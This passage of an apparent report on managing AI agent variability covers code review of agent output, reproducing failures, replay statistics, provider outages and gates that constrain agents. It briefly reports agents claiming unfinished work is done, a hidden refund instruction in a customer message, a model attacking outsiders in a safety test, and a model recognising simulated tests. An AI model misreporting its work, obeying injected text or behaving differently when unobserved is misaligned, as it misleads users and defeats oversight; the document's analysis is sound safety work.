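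Some evidence suggests that people build on agents' code. *Humans Integrate, Agents Fix* (2026) found that people who referred to an agent's pull request tended to do so to extend or build on its code. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 65 percent had noticed their code becoming more complex, bloated or hard to maintain. Neither result shows that an agent's biases spread through the code it reads.

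The agent's explanation arrives with the code and can anchor the review. Someone who reads it first tends to check whether the code does what the explanation describes, and may not ask what the code ought to do. In the example, the reviewer looked at the website's form because the explanation mentioned it. Carlucci and colleagues argue that this can happen even to a careful reviewer. A deterministic model's explanation would have the same effect. Sampling might even help, since a different explanation from a second run would be a reason to look more closely. But both runs could make the same assumption if the prompt left out the same fact each time.

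An experiment supports part of this pattern. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) showed 86 programmers short functions, each with an assertion, which is a line of code that states what the result should be. For example, one function returned the items two lists share, without duplicates, but a faulty assertion for it included duplicates in the result. The programmers accurately judged 74 percent of the correct assertions but only 49 percent of the faulty ones, about the same as guessing, and were equally confident about both.

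Explanations in plain language did not improve the programmers' accuracy overall. Programmers given poor explanations were less accurate than those given exact ones, but more confident than those given no explanation (4.25 out of 5, compared with 3.99). So a poor explanation can make a reviewer more confident without making them more accurate. However, the programmers judged only single lines about small functions, the explanations came from older models, and the experiment did not test whether reading the code first would have helped.

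*Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026) had 34 people review code changes with an AI recommending whether to accept or reject them. They followed the recommendations most often when these came with a moderate amount of explanation rather than the fullest. The experiment did not compare good recommendations with flawed ones, so it can't show whether explanations mislead people.

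The patterns are still hypotheses. Hollnagel designed FRAM for work that an analyst has observed, but Carlucci and colleagues relied on public documents, which describe how companies intend the work to be done. They used a language model to help find connections and suggest patterns, and they acknowledge that other analysts might draw the FRAM model differently. They dropped two candidate patterns, one because it was unrealistic given the controls they assumed and the other because it amounted to ordinary software quality management.

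FRAM also assumes that people and systems vary while doing their best under imperfect conditions. All four patterns can occur without an agent that has a strategy, but the method would not cover an agent that deliberately adapted its behaviour to avoid detection.

### How people absorb the variation

Studies of programmers give more detail on one part of the model, the people who receive the agent's output. Vella and Blincoe (2026), in *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, surveyed software engineers in October 2024 and again in April 2025, and 95 answered both times. Most reported spending less time writing code, and their work shifted modestly towards verification. Vella and Blincoe propose the term "supervisory engineering work" for directing an AI, judging its output and correcting its mistakes. The engineers felt more productive, but their concentration and mental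 effort suffered.

Those engineers were using earlier tools, but Wu and colleagues found a similar mix in August and September 2026. Agents had reduced the workload of 83 percent of their respondents, yet 63 percent found at least five of ten kinds of supervision very or extremely demanding. Half of all respondents reported both. About four in ten said agents often reported that work was finished when parts were missing or broken, and a similar share often got plausible but wrong output. In FRAM's terms, these outputs are imprecise, and developers have to spend time discovering that.

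Some reviewers respond by demanding more evidence, so less of the agent's variability reaches the shared code. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, asked 239 practitioners the same questions about changes written by people and by AI. If some uncertainty remained, 19 percent would block a person's change and 44 percent would block an AI's. They also gave higher priority to running AI-written code themselves, and more of them would rewrite part of it to check the logic.

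These are reports of what reviewers say they do. Records from software projects are less reassuring. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* — 

a 2026 analysis of project data and programmers' online discussions — found that half of agents' pull requests received no review comments, compared with 38 percent of people's. Someone may have read them without commenting, but 69 percent of Wu and colleagues' respondents agreed that line-by-line review cannot keep up with agents.

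When reviewers do comment, the exchange takes longer for AI-written code. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that its reviews went through 11.8 percent more rounds than reviews of human-written code. Much of the extra discussion may be supervision. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), 26 percent of people's comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an agent, compared with under 2 percent on human-written ones. The evidence on speed is mixed. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* found that projects accepted agents' changes several times faster than people's, while *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests* (2026) found that agents' changes took longer.

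People also add variability. How much freedom an agent gets seems to depend more on the developer using it than on the kind of work. Wu and colleagues asked developers how much freedom they gave their agents in eleven kinds of work, from planning to testing. Differences between developers explained 27.6 percent of the variance in their answers, while differences between kinds of work explained only 2.1 percent. Most of the rest could reflect developers adjusting to particular kinds of work in their own ways, or measurement error.

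*Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026), a study of a three-person engineering team at a financial start-up, shows how a reviewer can catch variation that an automated check misses. A test in an agent-built change had passed the automated check, but one engineer found that it failed in three of five runs on their own machine. If the test was equally erratic in the automated check, a single run would have passed 40 percent of the time. The team fixed the test before accepting the change.

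Information can also get lost between one function and the next. The same engineer approved two other changes on condition that somebody fix a misleading figure. The software recorded both as ordinary approvals, and the changes went into the shared code without the fix.

The burden extends beyond programming. BetterUp's *Workslop is the new busywork. And it's costing millions* reports a survey of 1,150 US desk workers, conducted with a Stanford lab. In the previous month, 40 percent had received AI-generated work that looked good but lacked substance, and each case took about two hours to resolve. These are the workers' own estimates, published by a company that sells workplace coaching.

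Such figures combine the extra work caused by poor output with the extra work caused by unpredictable output. Suppose 10 of an agent's 100 changes are faulty. If the faults occur only in the 20 changes that involve dates, a reviewer can catch them all by checking those 20 closely. If any change might be faulty, the reviewer has to check all 100. The agent is equally accurate in both cases, but unpredictable faults require five times as much checking. None of these surveys measured how much of the reported work was due to unpredictability.

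## How do you investigate a failure that may not happen again?

Unpredictable faults take a lot of work to investigate, as well as to check for. Suppose a company's agent refunds a customer €900 instead of €90. An engineer gives it the same request again, and it refunds €90. The agent could still be at fault. If it makes the mistake in 5 percent of runs, one repeat will come out right 95 percent of the time, and ten repeats will all come out right about 60 percent of the time. If the mistake recurs, the engineer learns that it is common in this situation, but not why it happens. The agent may have misread the customer's message, a policy document or a reply from the payment system, and repeating the run won't show which, because all three are the same each time.

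In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) recorded how often failures recurred when small models did back-office work in a simulated online shop. After a clear failure, the same model tried the task twice more, and in 46 of 124 cases it succeeded both times. A stronger model passed 92 percent of 210 first attempts, and only three of its failures recurred in either retry. These results come from one simulated shop, but they suggest that as agents improve, a larger share of their remaining failures will be hard to reproduce.

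A random draw may have decided the outcome of a failed run. An investigator can therefore often make more progress by asking how often the agent fails this way in the same situation, and what changes that rate, than by asking why it failed that time.

### What to record

To recreate the situation, the engineer needs everything the model received. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) lists the operator's standing instructions, the descriptions of the tools and the full message history. The engineer also needs the exact model version, the settings, every reply from a tool, the starting state of any files or databases, and the random seed if the service provides one. Many agents replace their earlier work with a summary when the text grows too long, and the log must then include the summary because that is what the model read.

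Canale and Soulis checked each reconstruction by repeating every recorded action and confirming that the shop's replies matched the originals byte for byte. Exact replay isn't guaranteed with hosted models, since their outputs may vary even at temperature zero. Shah instead reports how often the replayed model chooses its original action. A model run on a local machine with a fixed seed, handling one request at a time, replayed exactly.

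An exact replay helps an engineer see what happened, such as whether a tool returned the wrong customer's order. But it reproduces the failure every time, so the engineer can't tell from it whether the failure occurs in half of all runs or one in a million. To estimate the rate, the engineer has to rerun the model in the same situation with new random draws.

Companies don't always have to keep such logs. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) explains that the European Union's AI Act has given people a right to an explanation of some AI decisions since 2 August 2026. But the EU postponed the related logging duty for many high-risk systems until 2 December 2027. Until then, someone may be entitled to an explanation of a decision that nobody can reconstruct.

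### How many runs are enough?

If an agent fails with probability p, it completes n independent runs without a failure with probability (1 − p)^n. Statisticians usually treat a rate as ruled out if it would produce such a clean record less than 5 percent of the time. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives approximately

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is known as the rule of three.

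| Runs without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

After 300 clean runs, the agent might still fail about 1 percent of the time, which would mean 100 wrong refunds in every 10,000.

Showing that a repair has worked can take even more runs. To distinguish failure rates of $p_1$ and $p_2$, an engineer needs roughly this many runs of each version:

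$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

The 1.96 limits the chance of reporting a difference that doesn't exist to 5 percent (the significance level). The 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference of this size (the power). For rates of 4 and 2 percent, the formula gives about 1,140 runs of each version. With fewer runs, engineers can easily mistake chance for an improvement. If an agent fails 4 percent of the time and a change to its instructions has no effect, it still has about a 13 percent chance of completing 50 runs without a failure.

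Common failures take far fewer runs to study. About 80 runs of each version are enough to distinguish a 40 percent failure rate from a 20 percent one. An engineer can often raise the failure rate to such levels by restarting a failed run partway through, when the agent is already close to the mistake. On a hosted service, alternating between the two versions is also wise, so that a change to the service during the test affects both equally.

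### Finding the step that mattered

An engineer can find where a failed run went wrong by restarting it many times from each step and looking for the point where the failure rate jumps. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) did this with a model's written reasoning on ten hard mathematics problems that it solved 25 to 75 percent of the time. They took one right and one wrong solution to each problem and generated 100 new continuations from each sentence.

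In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The answer is 19, because the leading 6 takes only three binary digits (110) and each of the other four 6s takes four. At first the model was working toward 20, the result of counting four binary digits for every 6, and the share of continuations that reached the right answer fell steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12. In sentence 13 it set out to convert the number to decimal first, and the share rose sharply. Interrupting the model at that sentence and asking for an answer would have missed the change, because the model had not yet done the conversion.

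Across the 20 solutions, sentences that made a plan or reconsidered an earlier step affected the final answer more than calculations did. Someone who searches a transcript only for an arithmetic error may therefore miss the decision that led to it. *Thought Branches* (2025) also points out that reasoning models often bring a removed idea back later, so replacing a sentence to test its effect can understate its importance.

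Agents are harder to analyse because restarting at one step also reruns every later step. Shah gives the example of a customer's message with a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. Suppose the agent looks up the order, decides whether to refund it and then makes the payment, and that it decides wrongly 30 percent of the time. Restarting a failed run at either the lookup or the decision produces a wrong refund in 30 percent of cases, because both restarts include a fresh decision. Restarting at the payment produces a wrong refund every time. The lookup therefore seems to matter as much as the decision, even though it had no influence on what the agent decided. Shah's solution is to choose the latest step at which a restart still changes the outcome, which here is the decision.

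Shah tested this rule only on small artificial cases with known causes, and other rules give different answers. Mahale's alternative changes one step but reuses the original random numbers for all later steps. On an artificial four-step task, the two rules chose different steps in 52 of 60 runs. Shah's rule picked the tool call that produced the result, while Mahale's picked the earlier search whose findings the call used. Mahale considers both answers defensible, because Shah's rule finds where the outcome became inevitable and Mahale's finds the action that made the difference. Investigators should therefore state in their reports which of these they mean by "the cause".

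A restart also gives the agent another chance, which can make a useless correction look effective. Canale and Soulis therefore compared each correction with a placebo, restarting the run at the same step with the agent's original action. Although they had deliberately chosen failures that usually recurred, the agent succeeded 27.7 percent of the time when they restarted from a random step and corrected nothing.

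In one of their cases, an agent failed to send a customer a complete email about compensation for late deliveries. Thirteen models each proposed a correction, and nine of them rewrote the email. With seven of these rewrites, the agent succeeded in all five restarts, and with the other two it succeeded in four of five. With the placebo, it succeeded in one in five. Another model changed a refund one step earlier, and the agent failed all five times, whereas it had succeeded in three of five placebo runs. That correction seems to have done harm, but with so few restarts, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in six.

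A correction can work at a step other than the one where the trouble began. If an agent skips the refund policy at step 5 and pays the wrong amount at step 40, an engineer can repair the run at either step. Correcting the amount fixes this run, but getting the agent to read the policy might prevent other mistakes too. Using a model to investigate also adds some variation. When GPT-6 Luna diagnosed the same 62 failures twice, it chose the same step only 74 percent of the time.

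If the agent does the same thing at a step every time, such as skipping the policy, sampling that step again provides no new information. *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* (2026) checks for this limit before relying on replay. When it applies, the engineer has to change what the model sees, for instance by moving the policy into its instructions, and compare the results. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) makes this comparison at a single decision, because complete reruns can diverge for reasons unrelated to the change.

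The UK's AI Security Institute used this approach after Claude Mythos 5 attacked outsiders during one of its tests in July 2026. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) resumed the run from a summary of the model's earlier work, added facts to the summary and counted how often the model continued the attack. They also asked the model about the situation. Its answers often conflicted with what it did when it resumed the task, which is a good reason to count actions instead of relying on a model's account of itself.

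### When the fault is in the servers

Sometimes a failure rate rises because of a fault in the machinery that runs the model. On 20 February 2024, ChatGPT began producing nonsense. According to OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024), an optimisation had introduced a bug into the step that selects tokens. On certain GPU configurations, the kernels calculated wrong results, so the software chose slightly wrong tokens. OpenAI marked the issue as identified seven minutes after it announced an investigation, and reported normal operation about seven and a half hours later. The problem was obvious without a statistical test because a working chatbot almost never writes gibberish.

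Anthropic took weeks to sort out a less obvious problem the following year. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes three overlapping faults:

| Fault | Effect | Dates in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| The service sent some requests to servers set up for much longer texts | Worse answers from Claude Sonnet 4 | 5 August to mid-September |
| Engineers misconfigured some servers that use Google's TPU chips | Stray Thai or Chinese characters, obvious errors in code | 25 August to 2 September |
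| New code exposed a bug in the compiler, which translates programs for the chips | The software sometimes discarded the likeliest token | Late August to 12 September |

At first, Anthropic found users' complaints hard to distinguish from the normal variation in feedback. The routing fault initially affected only 0.8 percent of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change to how the service distributed traffic made the fault worse, and in the worst hour, two days later, it affected 16 percent of requests. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users had repeated trouble while others noticed nothing.

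The compiler bug was even more erratic. It appeared only with certain batch sizes and model configurations, and its behaviour changed when engineers switched on debugging tools. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Engineers never reproduced the bug on Sonnet 4, but they reversed the change there as a precaution.

Anthropic's usual tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. An average score can also hide a fault like the first one. If a model scored 80 percent on a test when run on the right servers and 40 percent on the wrong ones, sending 0.8 percent of requests to the wrong servers would lower its overall score only to 79.7 percent. Detecting that drop would take about 250,000 requests before the change and as many after it. An engineer who compared the two kinds of server directly could see the difference with a few dozen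 requests to each, but would first need to suspect the servers and have a log of which one handled each request. Anthropic's privacy rules also limited which conversations its engineers could read, so they often couldn't examine the failures themselves.

Anthropic responded with more sensitive tests, which it now also runs continuously on the live service. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes Mike Hearn, a programmer who was surprised by the apparent lack of unit tests, which check one small piece of a program. His criticism is reasonable for the compiler bug, because picking out the highest scores from a list has an exact right answer. A test of that piece would not need to allow for random sampling, though it would have had to cover the batch sizes that triggered the bug.

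In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* described three more problems, this time in the company's coding tool, which Anthropic again had trouble separating from normal variation. One of them followed a fixed pattern. Once a user had left a session idle for more than an hour, a bug deleted the model's earlier reasoning at every later turn, which made the model forgetful and repetitive. Engineers needed over a week to confirm the cause, partly because an unrelated display change hid the bug in most command-line sessions. So when an engineer can't repeat a failure, the reason may be a missing trigger condition rather than randomness.

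### Learning from the runs that succeed

Leveson doubts that studying success, as Safety-II recommends, helps much after an accident, because investigators already know, for example, why drivers normally brake in time. But they often don't know why an AI agent normally succeeds. To find out, they can run the agent 100 times in the same situation and compare the successes with the failures. This is rarely possible with people because they remember earlier attempts.

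Suppose 20 of the 100 runs failed, and the agent skipped reading the refund policy in 15 of those 20. Someone who read only the failures would probably blame the skipped policy. But if the agent also skipped it in 60 of the 80 successful runs, it fails 20 percent of the time whether or not it reads the policy. If it skipped the policy in only 10 of the successful runs, the failure rate is 60 percent when it skips the policy and about 7 percent when it doesn't. Even then, something else might cause both the skipping and the failure. The engineer can test this by restarting runs at that step and making the agent read the policy in half of them.

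This supports the Safety-II advice to study success, because an engineer can't tell from the failures alone which ordinary actions matter. However, the engineer learns less from the comparison than Hollnagel and colleagues hoped to learn from studying how people adjust when conditions change, because differences between runs of the same situation come from noise. To study adjustment, the engineer also has to vary the situation, as Singh and colleagues did when they broke one assumption behind a working plan.

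Comparing just two runs is risky. *Unified Context Evolution for LLM Agents* (2026) has a model look for the earliest decision where a successful and a failed run diverged. This is a sensible place to start, but that difference may be trivial, and the runs soon have little in common. In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026), researchers removed the first action that a web-browsing agent had chosen. By the next step, the agent chose the same action in the original and altered runs in only 28 percent of pairs.

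*Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) describes a coding agent that read a test file on its third turn and then fixed a bug. In an alternative run from the same point, it read the documentation instead and failed. According to the paper, this one pair does not establish the cause, since the second run might have failed anyway. Many restarts from each branch would show whether reading the test file raises the success rate.

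Other differences between successful and failed runs may be symptoms of the failure. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) compares their lengths, on the hypothesis that failing agents take more steps because they get stuck. If that is right, limiting the number of steps would end the failed runs sooner without making them succeed.

### What a replay leaves out

Replaying an agent's actions hundreds of times on real systems to measure how often it fails could repeat the harm, such as issuing a wrong refund. Investigators therefore use simulated tools, but a model may recognise that they are simulated. GPT-6 Astra showed so much awareness of the simulation that Järviniemi and colleagues excluded it from their analysis of the incident. A replay with such a model may show only how it behaves when it believes nothing is at stake.

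A replay also doesn't show how often the situation arises. If an agent fails in 40 percent of replays but meets the situation only once in 10,000 jobs, it fails this way once in 25,000 jobs. If a busy season makes the situation ten times as common, the agent will fail this way ten times as often, but the failure rate in replays will still be 40 percent.

A replay also leaves out the people involved. In the earlier example, an agent removed a check for negative quantities from a program that processes orders. A replay could show how often the agent removes the check given the same instructions. It couldn't show why the developer forgot to mention bulk uploads, why the reviewer looked only at the website's order form, or whether both were rushing to meet the same deadline. To learn that, investigators have to interview them and look at their workload that week, as they would after a hospital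 accident. They can't rerun the review with the same reviewer, who now knows about the missing check and would look for it.

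## Which variability should engineers remove, bound or use?

Once investigators know how a failure happened, engineers must decide what to change. If random variation played a part, they can remove it, so that the same request always gets the same result. They can also bound it by limiting what the system may do and letting its behavior vary within those limits. Or they can use it by generating several outputs and having a person or program choose among them.

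One product may need engineers to remove variability in some tasks, bound it in others and use it in the rest. Suppose a bank's assistant sends payments, answers questions about them and looks into suspicious ones. A customer who asks it to send €250 wants exactly €250 to leave the account. If the customer asks why a payment was late, the answer can be worded in many ways, as long as the facts are right. When a payment looks like fraud, nobody knows the explanation yet, so several suggestions may be more useful than one.

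### Sending exactly €250

The model can help the customer fill in the payment form, but it should not handle the amount after that. If it copied amounts correctly 99.99 percent of the time, it would still get 100 wrong in every million. Instead, the customer confirms the amount on the screen and ordinary code passes it on. The code stores it as 25,000 cents, because the usual number format on computers cannot hold fractions such as 0.10 exactly. It also gives the payment a unique reference, so that if the connection drops and the software retries, the bank recognises the repeat and does not pay twice. The bank loses nothing by removing this variation, because only one amount is right.

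A model can also write such code in advance. In *Compiled AI*, Trooskens, Sharma and colleagues (2026) had a model write short functions from a specification, and afterwards ran only the code. Automated checks first looked for security flaws and syntax errors, ran the code on test cases and compared its results with known answers. In a test on 400 tasks that involved picking a function and filling in its parameters, the checks rejected the code for 16. The code for the rest was 100 percent reproducible, compared with 95 percent for a model that handled each request afresh at temperature zero. Writing the code used about as many tokens as 17 direct requests, so the method saved tokens after about 17 requests.

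Their test on 5,680 invoices shows the drawback of removing variation more clearly. Fixed text-matching rules extracted 20.3 percent of the key fields correctly, while a model extracted 80.0 percent. Hundreds of suppliers lay out their invoices differently, and the rules found only about a tenth of the customer names. Much of the model's variation between invoices was adjustment to these layouts, which the rules could not reproduce. A combined system, in which code controlled the order of steps and called the model only to read the fields, also scored 80.0 percent. *Blueprint First, Model Second* (2025) divides the work in the same way.

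However, fixed code can act on a wrong reading. In an insurance example from Trooskens and colleagues, a model reads a patient's chart and code decides whether to cover a drug. One way to qualify is to have a body mass index of at least 30 and to have tried another treatment without success. Suppose a patient meets the second condition but has an index of 29, and the model reports 31. The number is plausible, so a range check accepts it, and the code approves the drug.

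Fixed workflows can also go out of date. *Progressive Crystallization* (Malik, 2026) describes a system for handling faults in Microsoft's cloud network. Agents investigate new kinds of fault freely. After at least ten successful runs with no safety violations, at least 90 percent of which followed the same sequence of actions, the platform can turn that sequence into a mostly fixed workflow that calls a model only to interpret information. After 50 more successes and a human review, it can drop the model. Over eight months, the share of runs that used no model rose from zero to about 45 percent, and the agent cost per incident fell by more than 70 percent. The operator reported these figures itself, and there was no control group.

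One fixed workflow broke when a firmware update changed the format of a command's output. The platform brought the model back to read the new format, then returned to a fixed workflow after a series of clean runs. This worked because the failure was visible. If the update had put a different number in the expected place, the code might have kept running with wrong data. The required numbers of clean runs are also low for dangerous actions, since even 50 are compatible with a failure rate of about 6 percent.

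### Explaining a late payment

The bank's code gives the model the facts it needs to answer the customer's question, such as the amount, the date, the fee and the recorded reason for the delay, and the model words the reply. Other code checks every figure in the reply against the records and rejects any reply that promises compensation. After two rejections, the bank sends a standard text. Some of the remaining variation is useful, because a worried customer needs a different reply from one who only wants a date, and the rest does little harm.

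This check might reject a correct reply that changed 14 days to "two weeks", and it would accept a reply that gave the right fee for the wrong reason.

Engineers can also limit an agent's actions. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, tested this in a simulated airline whose booking tools carried out any well-formed command, even one that company policy prohibited. Their agent used GPT-4o-mini, an older budget model. In 78 percent of its failures, it left the records wrong without any tool reporting an error, and retrying is little help when nobody can tell that a run has failed.

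The researchers added four gates, short programs that check a proposed command against the database and block it if it breaks a rule. The success rate rose from 29.6 to 42.0 percent, and by almost the same amount when they repeated the test with new random seeds. The share of tasks the agent completed in all five runs rose from 8 to 26 percent. With GPT-5.2, a stronger model, the success rate rose from 61.2 to 71.6 percent, but the gates worsened results on three tasks, and the researchers did not repeat that test.

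Most of the improvement came from one gate, which blocked cancellations that the policy did not allow. All 161 of its blocks were correct, compared with only 2 of 42 for a gate on baggage changes. A blocked agent has to find a permitted way to finish the job, and on one task the same gate kept blocking the agent, which failed every time. When a gate crashed, the system let the command through. That avoids needless refusals in an experiment, but a bank should hold a payment when its check isn't working.

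Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, recommend this design more generally. They argue that engineers should guard AI with simpler components they can verify, because they do not understand its inner workings well enough to rule out faults. This is harder when the guard needs the same abilities as the AI. A bank's gate can read a balance from a database, but a guard for a self-driving car has to recognise other cars.

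### Investigating a suspicious payment

Suppose a customer tries to send €4,800 to a new recipient at two in the morning. The bank holds the payment, and the assistant generates ten possible explanations and groups those that mean the same thing. The explanations might be that a thief has taken over the account, that a fraudster has talked the customer into paying, or that the customer is putting down a deposit on a flat. An analyst then checks them against the evidence.

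Suppose the right explanation is the model's most common suggestion in 60 percent of cases, its second most common in 25 percent and its third in 10 percent. An analyst who saw only the most common suggestion would have the right explanation 60 percent of the time, while one who saw all three would have it 95 percent of the time. If she checks the three in that order, spends 10 minutes on each and stops when she finds the right one, checking takes her 15.5 minutes on average instead of 10, and this extra time is the main drawback of the variety for the bank.

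She should not treat how often the model gave an explanation as the probability that it is true. All ten attempts could also miss the answer for the same reason, for instance if the model wasn't given the record showing that the customer's phone number had changed the day before.

The best-documented systems that use variation, such as AlphaEvolve, have automatic checks. When a check fails, the system Trooskens and colleagues built generates new code with the error messages added to the prompt. Malik's platform uses people as well as automated tests. Its agents explore new faults, pause for approval before changing anything, and record what worked. Neither Malik nor Trooskens and colleagues measured how much the randomness contributed. They also did not test whether giving fraud analysts several explanations helps them catch more fraud, so a bank would have to test this itself.

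### Choosing a response

How much harm a varying output does depends on more than how often it is wrong. Let q be the chance that an output is wrong, d the chance that a check catches a wrong output before it takes effect, and u the chance that someone reverses an uncaught error before it does damage. The chance that an output does harm is then

$$q(1-d)(1-u)$$

If 2 percent of the assistant's explanations are wrong, the check catches 80 percent of those, and staff correct half of the rest in time, then 0.02 × 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.2 percent, of explanations do harm. Multiplying this by the average loss from a harmful explanation gives the expected cost of errors per explanation. The variation is worth keeping if it brings in more per explanation than the errors and the checking cost together.

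An engineer therefore has to ask whether the variation follows the situation, whether there is a good check before harm, and whether someone can undo the action. For the bank, the answers might be as follows:

| Task | Does the variation follow the situation? | Is there a good check before harm? | Can the bank undo it? | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending a confirmed amount | No, any variation is an error | Yes, for the amount | Often not | Remove |
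| Wording an explanation | Partly | For figures, less so for reasons | Usually, with a correction | Bound |
| Suggesting explanations for a held payment | Not between attempts at one case | Yes, the analyst | Yes, the money has not moved | Use |
| Closing a customer's account | It should | Not a reliable one | Only after harm to the customer | Leave to a person |

The ten explanations are of the same payment, so they differ only because of noise. They are still useful because the analyst can check them while the money stays where it is. If the bank acted on one explanation automatically, the same noise would determine which customers lost access to their accounts.

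These questions rarely have a clear yes-or-no answer. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) points out that a guardrail can misjudge whether an action breaks a policy, and that an action's effects outside the system may be irreversible. An action can also quickly become harder to undo. A bank may be able to recover a mistaken transfer within minutes, but not after the recipient has withdrawn the money.

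### What supervisors need

The analyst can stop a fraud only if the bank has designed its systems to let her. Leveson takes her three conditions for human resilience from Rasmussen: people must be able to detect a hazard, get accurate information in time and intervene. A doctor, for example, needs to hear about a bad reaction to a drug while its effects are still reversible. People may be able to intervene with something as simple as an "undo" button.

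In the airline test, the agent could break the policy and report that it had finished, and a supervisor reading the transcript would see no sign of the failure. A bank can give its staff an independent warning by comparing completed payments with the instructions customers confirmed, using records that the assistant cannot change.

It is difficult to give reviewers timely information when agents do a lot of work. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found 15 commercial systems that pause an agent until a person approves an action. Most of these systems ask about every individual command or call. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) warns that a large group of agents generates more requests than people can meaningfully review. If 200 agents each made 30 requests a day and each request took a minute to review, the bank would need 100 hours of review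 a day. If gates handled the clear cases and passed on only 2 percent of requests, reviewers could spend five minutes on each and finish in 10 hours. They would then have time to look at the agent's earlier steps, which matters because a series of harmless-looking steps can add up to a violation.

An intervention has to take effect before the harm occurs. An alert after an instant transfer may come too late, whereas holding the transfer gives the analyst time to act. Stopping the agent should also leave things in a safe state. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a train that halts when it fails. A bank could likewise hold the remaining payments in a batch when someone stops the assistant halfway through.

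Leveson adds that software expected to respond to hazards also needs to detect them. When the airline gates blocked a command, they returned the reason, so the agent could look for another way. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that some of the improvement may have come from these messages rather than from the blocking.

### Does constraining variability also prevent success?

Provan, Woods and colleagues (2020), in *Safety II professionals*, contrast two ways of managing safety. Under centralised control, which they identify with Safety-I, an organisation decides in advance what is safe, writes procedures and monitors whether staff follow them. Under guided adaptability, their name for the Safety-II approach, the organisation expects plans to fall short and helps staff adapt safely. It tries to anticipate trouble, keeps spare resources ready, shares information between departments and studies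 how people actually work. A bank might keep extra analysts on call for a wave of fraud and let them slow payments even when the bank loses business as a result.

Provan and colleagues want organisations to keep control and build guided adaptability on it. They argue that variation is inevitable, so managers should make it safe instead of simply suppressing or encouraging it. This is sensible advice about the analysts, but it applies less well to a model's noise, which engineers can often remove with repeatable computation or fixed code. Provan and colleagues also write that only people can adapt to a complex and changing world. That is too strong for narrow tasks, since GPT-5.5 changed its plan in most runs when Singh and colleagues broke the method it had been using.

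Hollnagel warns, in a passage that Leveson quotes, that constraining performance variability cannot prevent failures because it "would also affect the desired acceptable outcomes". The cancellation gate is a counterexample, because it blocked 161 commands, none of which a correct solution needed, and the agent succeeded more often with it. But the baggage gate fits the warning, because 40 of its 42 blocks stopped something that a correct solution required. The fixed invoice rules fit it too, because they gave the same results on every run but missed most of the fields.

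Whether a constraint prevents success therefore depends on how well it separates wrong actions from right ones. Engineers can measure this, but they have to count the good actions it blocks as well as the bad ones. A team that counted only prevented violations would see that the baggage gate stopped two and would miss the 40 mistakes.

A constraint can also allow exceptions. Leveson notes that aircraft crews now have override codes for the locked cockpit door. A bank could let a senior analyst release a payment that a gate had blocked, provided she recorded her reason. The assistant should not be able to override the gate, because then the gate would no longer limit it.

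### What standards and regulators require

Software standards and laws treat variation in different ways, and many of the texts written for AI are still proposals. DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, is not a law, but American and European authorities accept it as a way to meet their binding certification rules. Developers must trace requirements through to code and tests, and the standard's levels require more work where a failure could be more serious. The standard does not equate these levels with failure rates, so a developer cannot simply substitute a good average over many test runs for the required work.

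This approach suits a learned model poorly. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) acknowledges that developers may not be able to fully describe such a model's behaviour through requirements. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. A second proposal, applying them to particular areas of aviation, was due in 2026, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*. EASA also took comments until August 2026 on a concept paper on more advanced automation. None of these proposals is binding.

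EASA's position on tools depends roughly on whether there is a good check before harm. If someone fully and independently verifies a tool's outputs, the tool may not need formal qualification. If people rely on the outputs without such verification, EASA wants the tool qualified to a level that matches the risk. It also warns that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

Two industry bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, have been drafting ED-324, a standard for aircraft systems that use machine learning. In August 2025 they aimed to publish it in June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025), while EUROCAE has listed it as a draft due by 31 December 2026. Engineers can make a model's outputs repeatable, so EUROCAE's working group is too broad in describing AI as having "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities", unlike other avionics software. It is harder to know what the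 model will do with an input that nobody has tested.

IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems in industry, is voluntary unless a law, regulator or contract requires it. At the highest of its four levels, a continuously operating safety function should fail dangerously less than once in 100 million hours. Showing this with 95% confidence through testing alone would take about 300 million hours without a failure, or about 34,000 years for a single unit. For software, the standard therefore recommends development techniques for each level, and its 2010 edition advises against using AI to correct faults above the lowest level. Bloomfield and Rushby likewise conclude that testing alone cannot justify the failure rates critical systems need, which are typically below one in a billion uses.

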